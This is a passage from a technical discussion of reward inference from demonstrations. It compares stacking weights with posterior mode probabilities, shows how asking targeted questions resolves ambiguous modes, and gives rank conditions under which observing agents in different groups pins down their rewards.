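3. For each group k and each observation yᵢ, estimate p_k(yᵢ), the probability that the group would give to yᵢ if it had seen only the other observations. This requires no new runs, because we can reweight the existing draws by 1/P(yᵢ | R).
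4. Choose weights w_k that add up to 1 and maximize Σᵢ log Σ_k w_k p_k(yᵢ).
5. Add more chains until the maximum stops rising.

Steps 3 to 5 take very little computation compared with the sampling. However, the weights measure how useful each group is for prediction, which can be very different from its posterior probability. Suppose one mode predicts that the demonstrator turns left with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and we observe 60 left turns and 40 right turns. If the modes started out equally probable, the posterior odds are 9²⁰ to 1 in favour of the first. Stacking gives the first mode a weight of only 62.5%, because the combined prediction is 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6, which matches the data.

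The posterior is right if a single reward produced all the turns. Stacking predicts better if some turns came from a person who likes hills and others from one who doesn't. In a similar example, Yao and colleagues fit a model with only one centre to 100 points drawn in equal proportions from around 10 and −10. Nearly all the posterior probability falls on one side, while stacking gives that side a weight of 0.52. They argue that several modes often mean the model is wrong, and that prediction is then the better goal.

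For reward inference, this argument depends on what we want to predict. In the fork task, both modes predict "go" equally well, so all combinations of weights score equally in step 4. Yao and colleagues add a weak prior that favours groups with larger effective sample sizes. With this prior, if three of four equally long chains had started on the positive side, the positive mode would get a weight of about 75%, although its correct probability is 50%.

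The stopping rule in step 5 is more worrying, because in the fork task it would allow us to stop after finding only the positive mode. Yao and colleagues see no need to find every mode that makes the same predictions, and a chain in the negative mode wouldn't improve the prediction of "go". But an agent that has to choose a road needs to know about both modes.

To get posterior probabilities instead, we would have to integrate the posterior density over each mode. With one weight, the height of the peak times its width approximates this integral well, but with many weights and curved ridges, the integral is about as hard to compute as the original problem is to solve. Yao and colleagues tested stacking on topic models, several kinds of regression and neural networks, but not on inferred rewards.

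### Asking instead of sampling

Better sampling can reveal that the data are ambiguous, but resolving the ambiguity requires new data. In the fork task, a perfect sampler would give a 50% probability that the demonstrator likes hills. Observing the demonstrator's choice of road once would raise the probability of the correct answer to 99.8% on average.

The right kind of data also makes sampling easier. Each observed choice of "go" raises the barrier by nearly 0.7 nats, whereas left turns at the fork lower the barrier for a chain stuck on the negative side:

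| Observed left turns, after 20 choices of "go" | Barrier from the negative mode (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.6 |
| 1 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1.3 |

After one left turn, a chain already in the negative mode can still take a long time to leave it. The analyst should therefore start new chains on both sides after each answer and compare the modes they find.

Asking a question is most clearly worthwhile when planning is slow, as in the earlier example of a chain that needs 56 years to cross between the modes once. Questions can also distinguish among many modes at once. Ten independent fork tasks start with 1,024 equally probable combinations of signs, and observing one choice at each fork leaves a single combination with about 98% of the probability. But we can choose such questions only if we know where the modes' predictions differ, so we need to have found at least some of the modes. We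 can do this with little computation by starting many short chains and comparing their predictions, as described earlier.

If the analyst knows a symmetry that maps one mode to another, the sampler can use it to jump between them. This takes less effort than asking people for more data, and it gives the correct probabilities for the data already available. Asking is still worthwhile if the modes lead to different actions, but not if they are relabelled copies of the same rewards.

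New data can also remove ridges. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's model of altruistic agents, watching one group determines each agent's own reward only up to shaping, even if we know how altruistic everyone is. Watching the same agent in a different group can remove this ambiguity, because the other agents behave differently and the same action therefore has different consequences, as it would in a second environment.

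Villin and Dimitrakakis give an exact condition for this to help. For each action and each of the two groups, they form the matrix I − γT, where T contains the transition probabilities that the agent faces given the others' behaviour. They put the two groups' matrices side by side for each action, then stack the results for all actions. If there are S states and the combined matrix has rank 2S − 1, observing a selfish agent in both groups determines its reward up to a constant. An altruistic agent's reward can still shift by a different amount in each state until we have also observed the agents it cares about in two suitable groups. One extra agent can be enough, because three agents in a two-player game can form three pairs, so we can observe each agent with two partners.

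The two-state loop satisfies the same condition. Watching the demonstrator both with and without failed moves gave a system of rank 3, leaving only a constant undetermined. If the two environments had been identical, the rank would have been 2 and the second set of demonstrations would have removed no ambiguity.

Some modes, such as the reversed planner with the reversed reward, remain whatever we observe. A sampler that jumps between this pair and the original pair will visit them in proportion to their prior probabilities, however many demonstrations we add.
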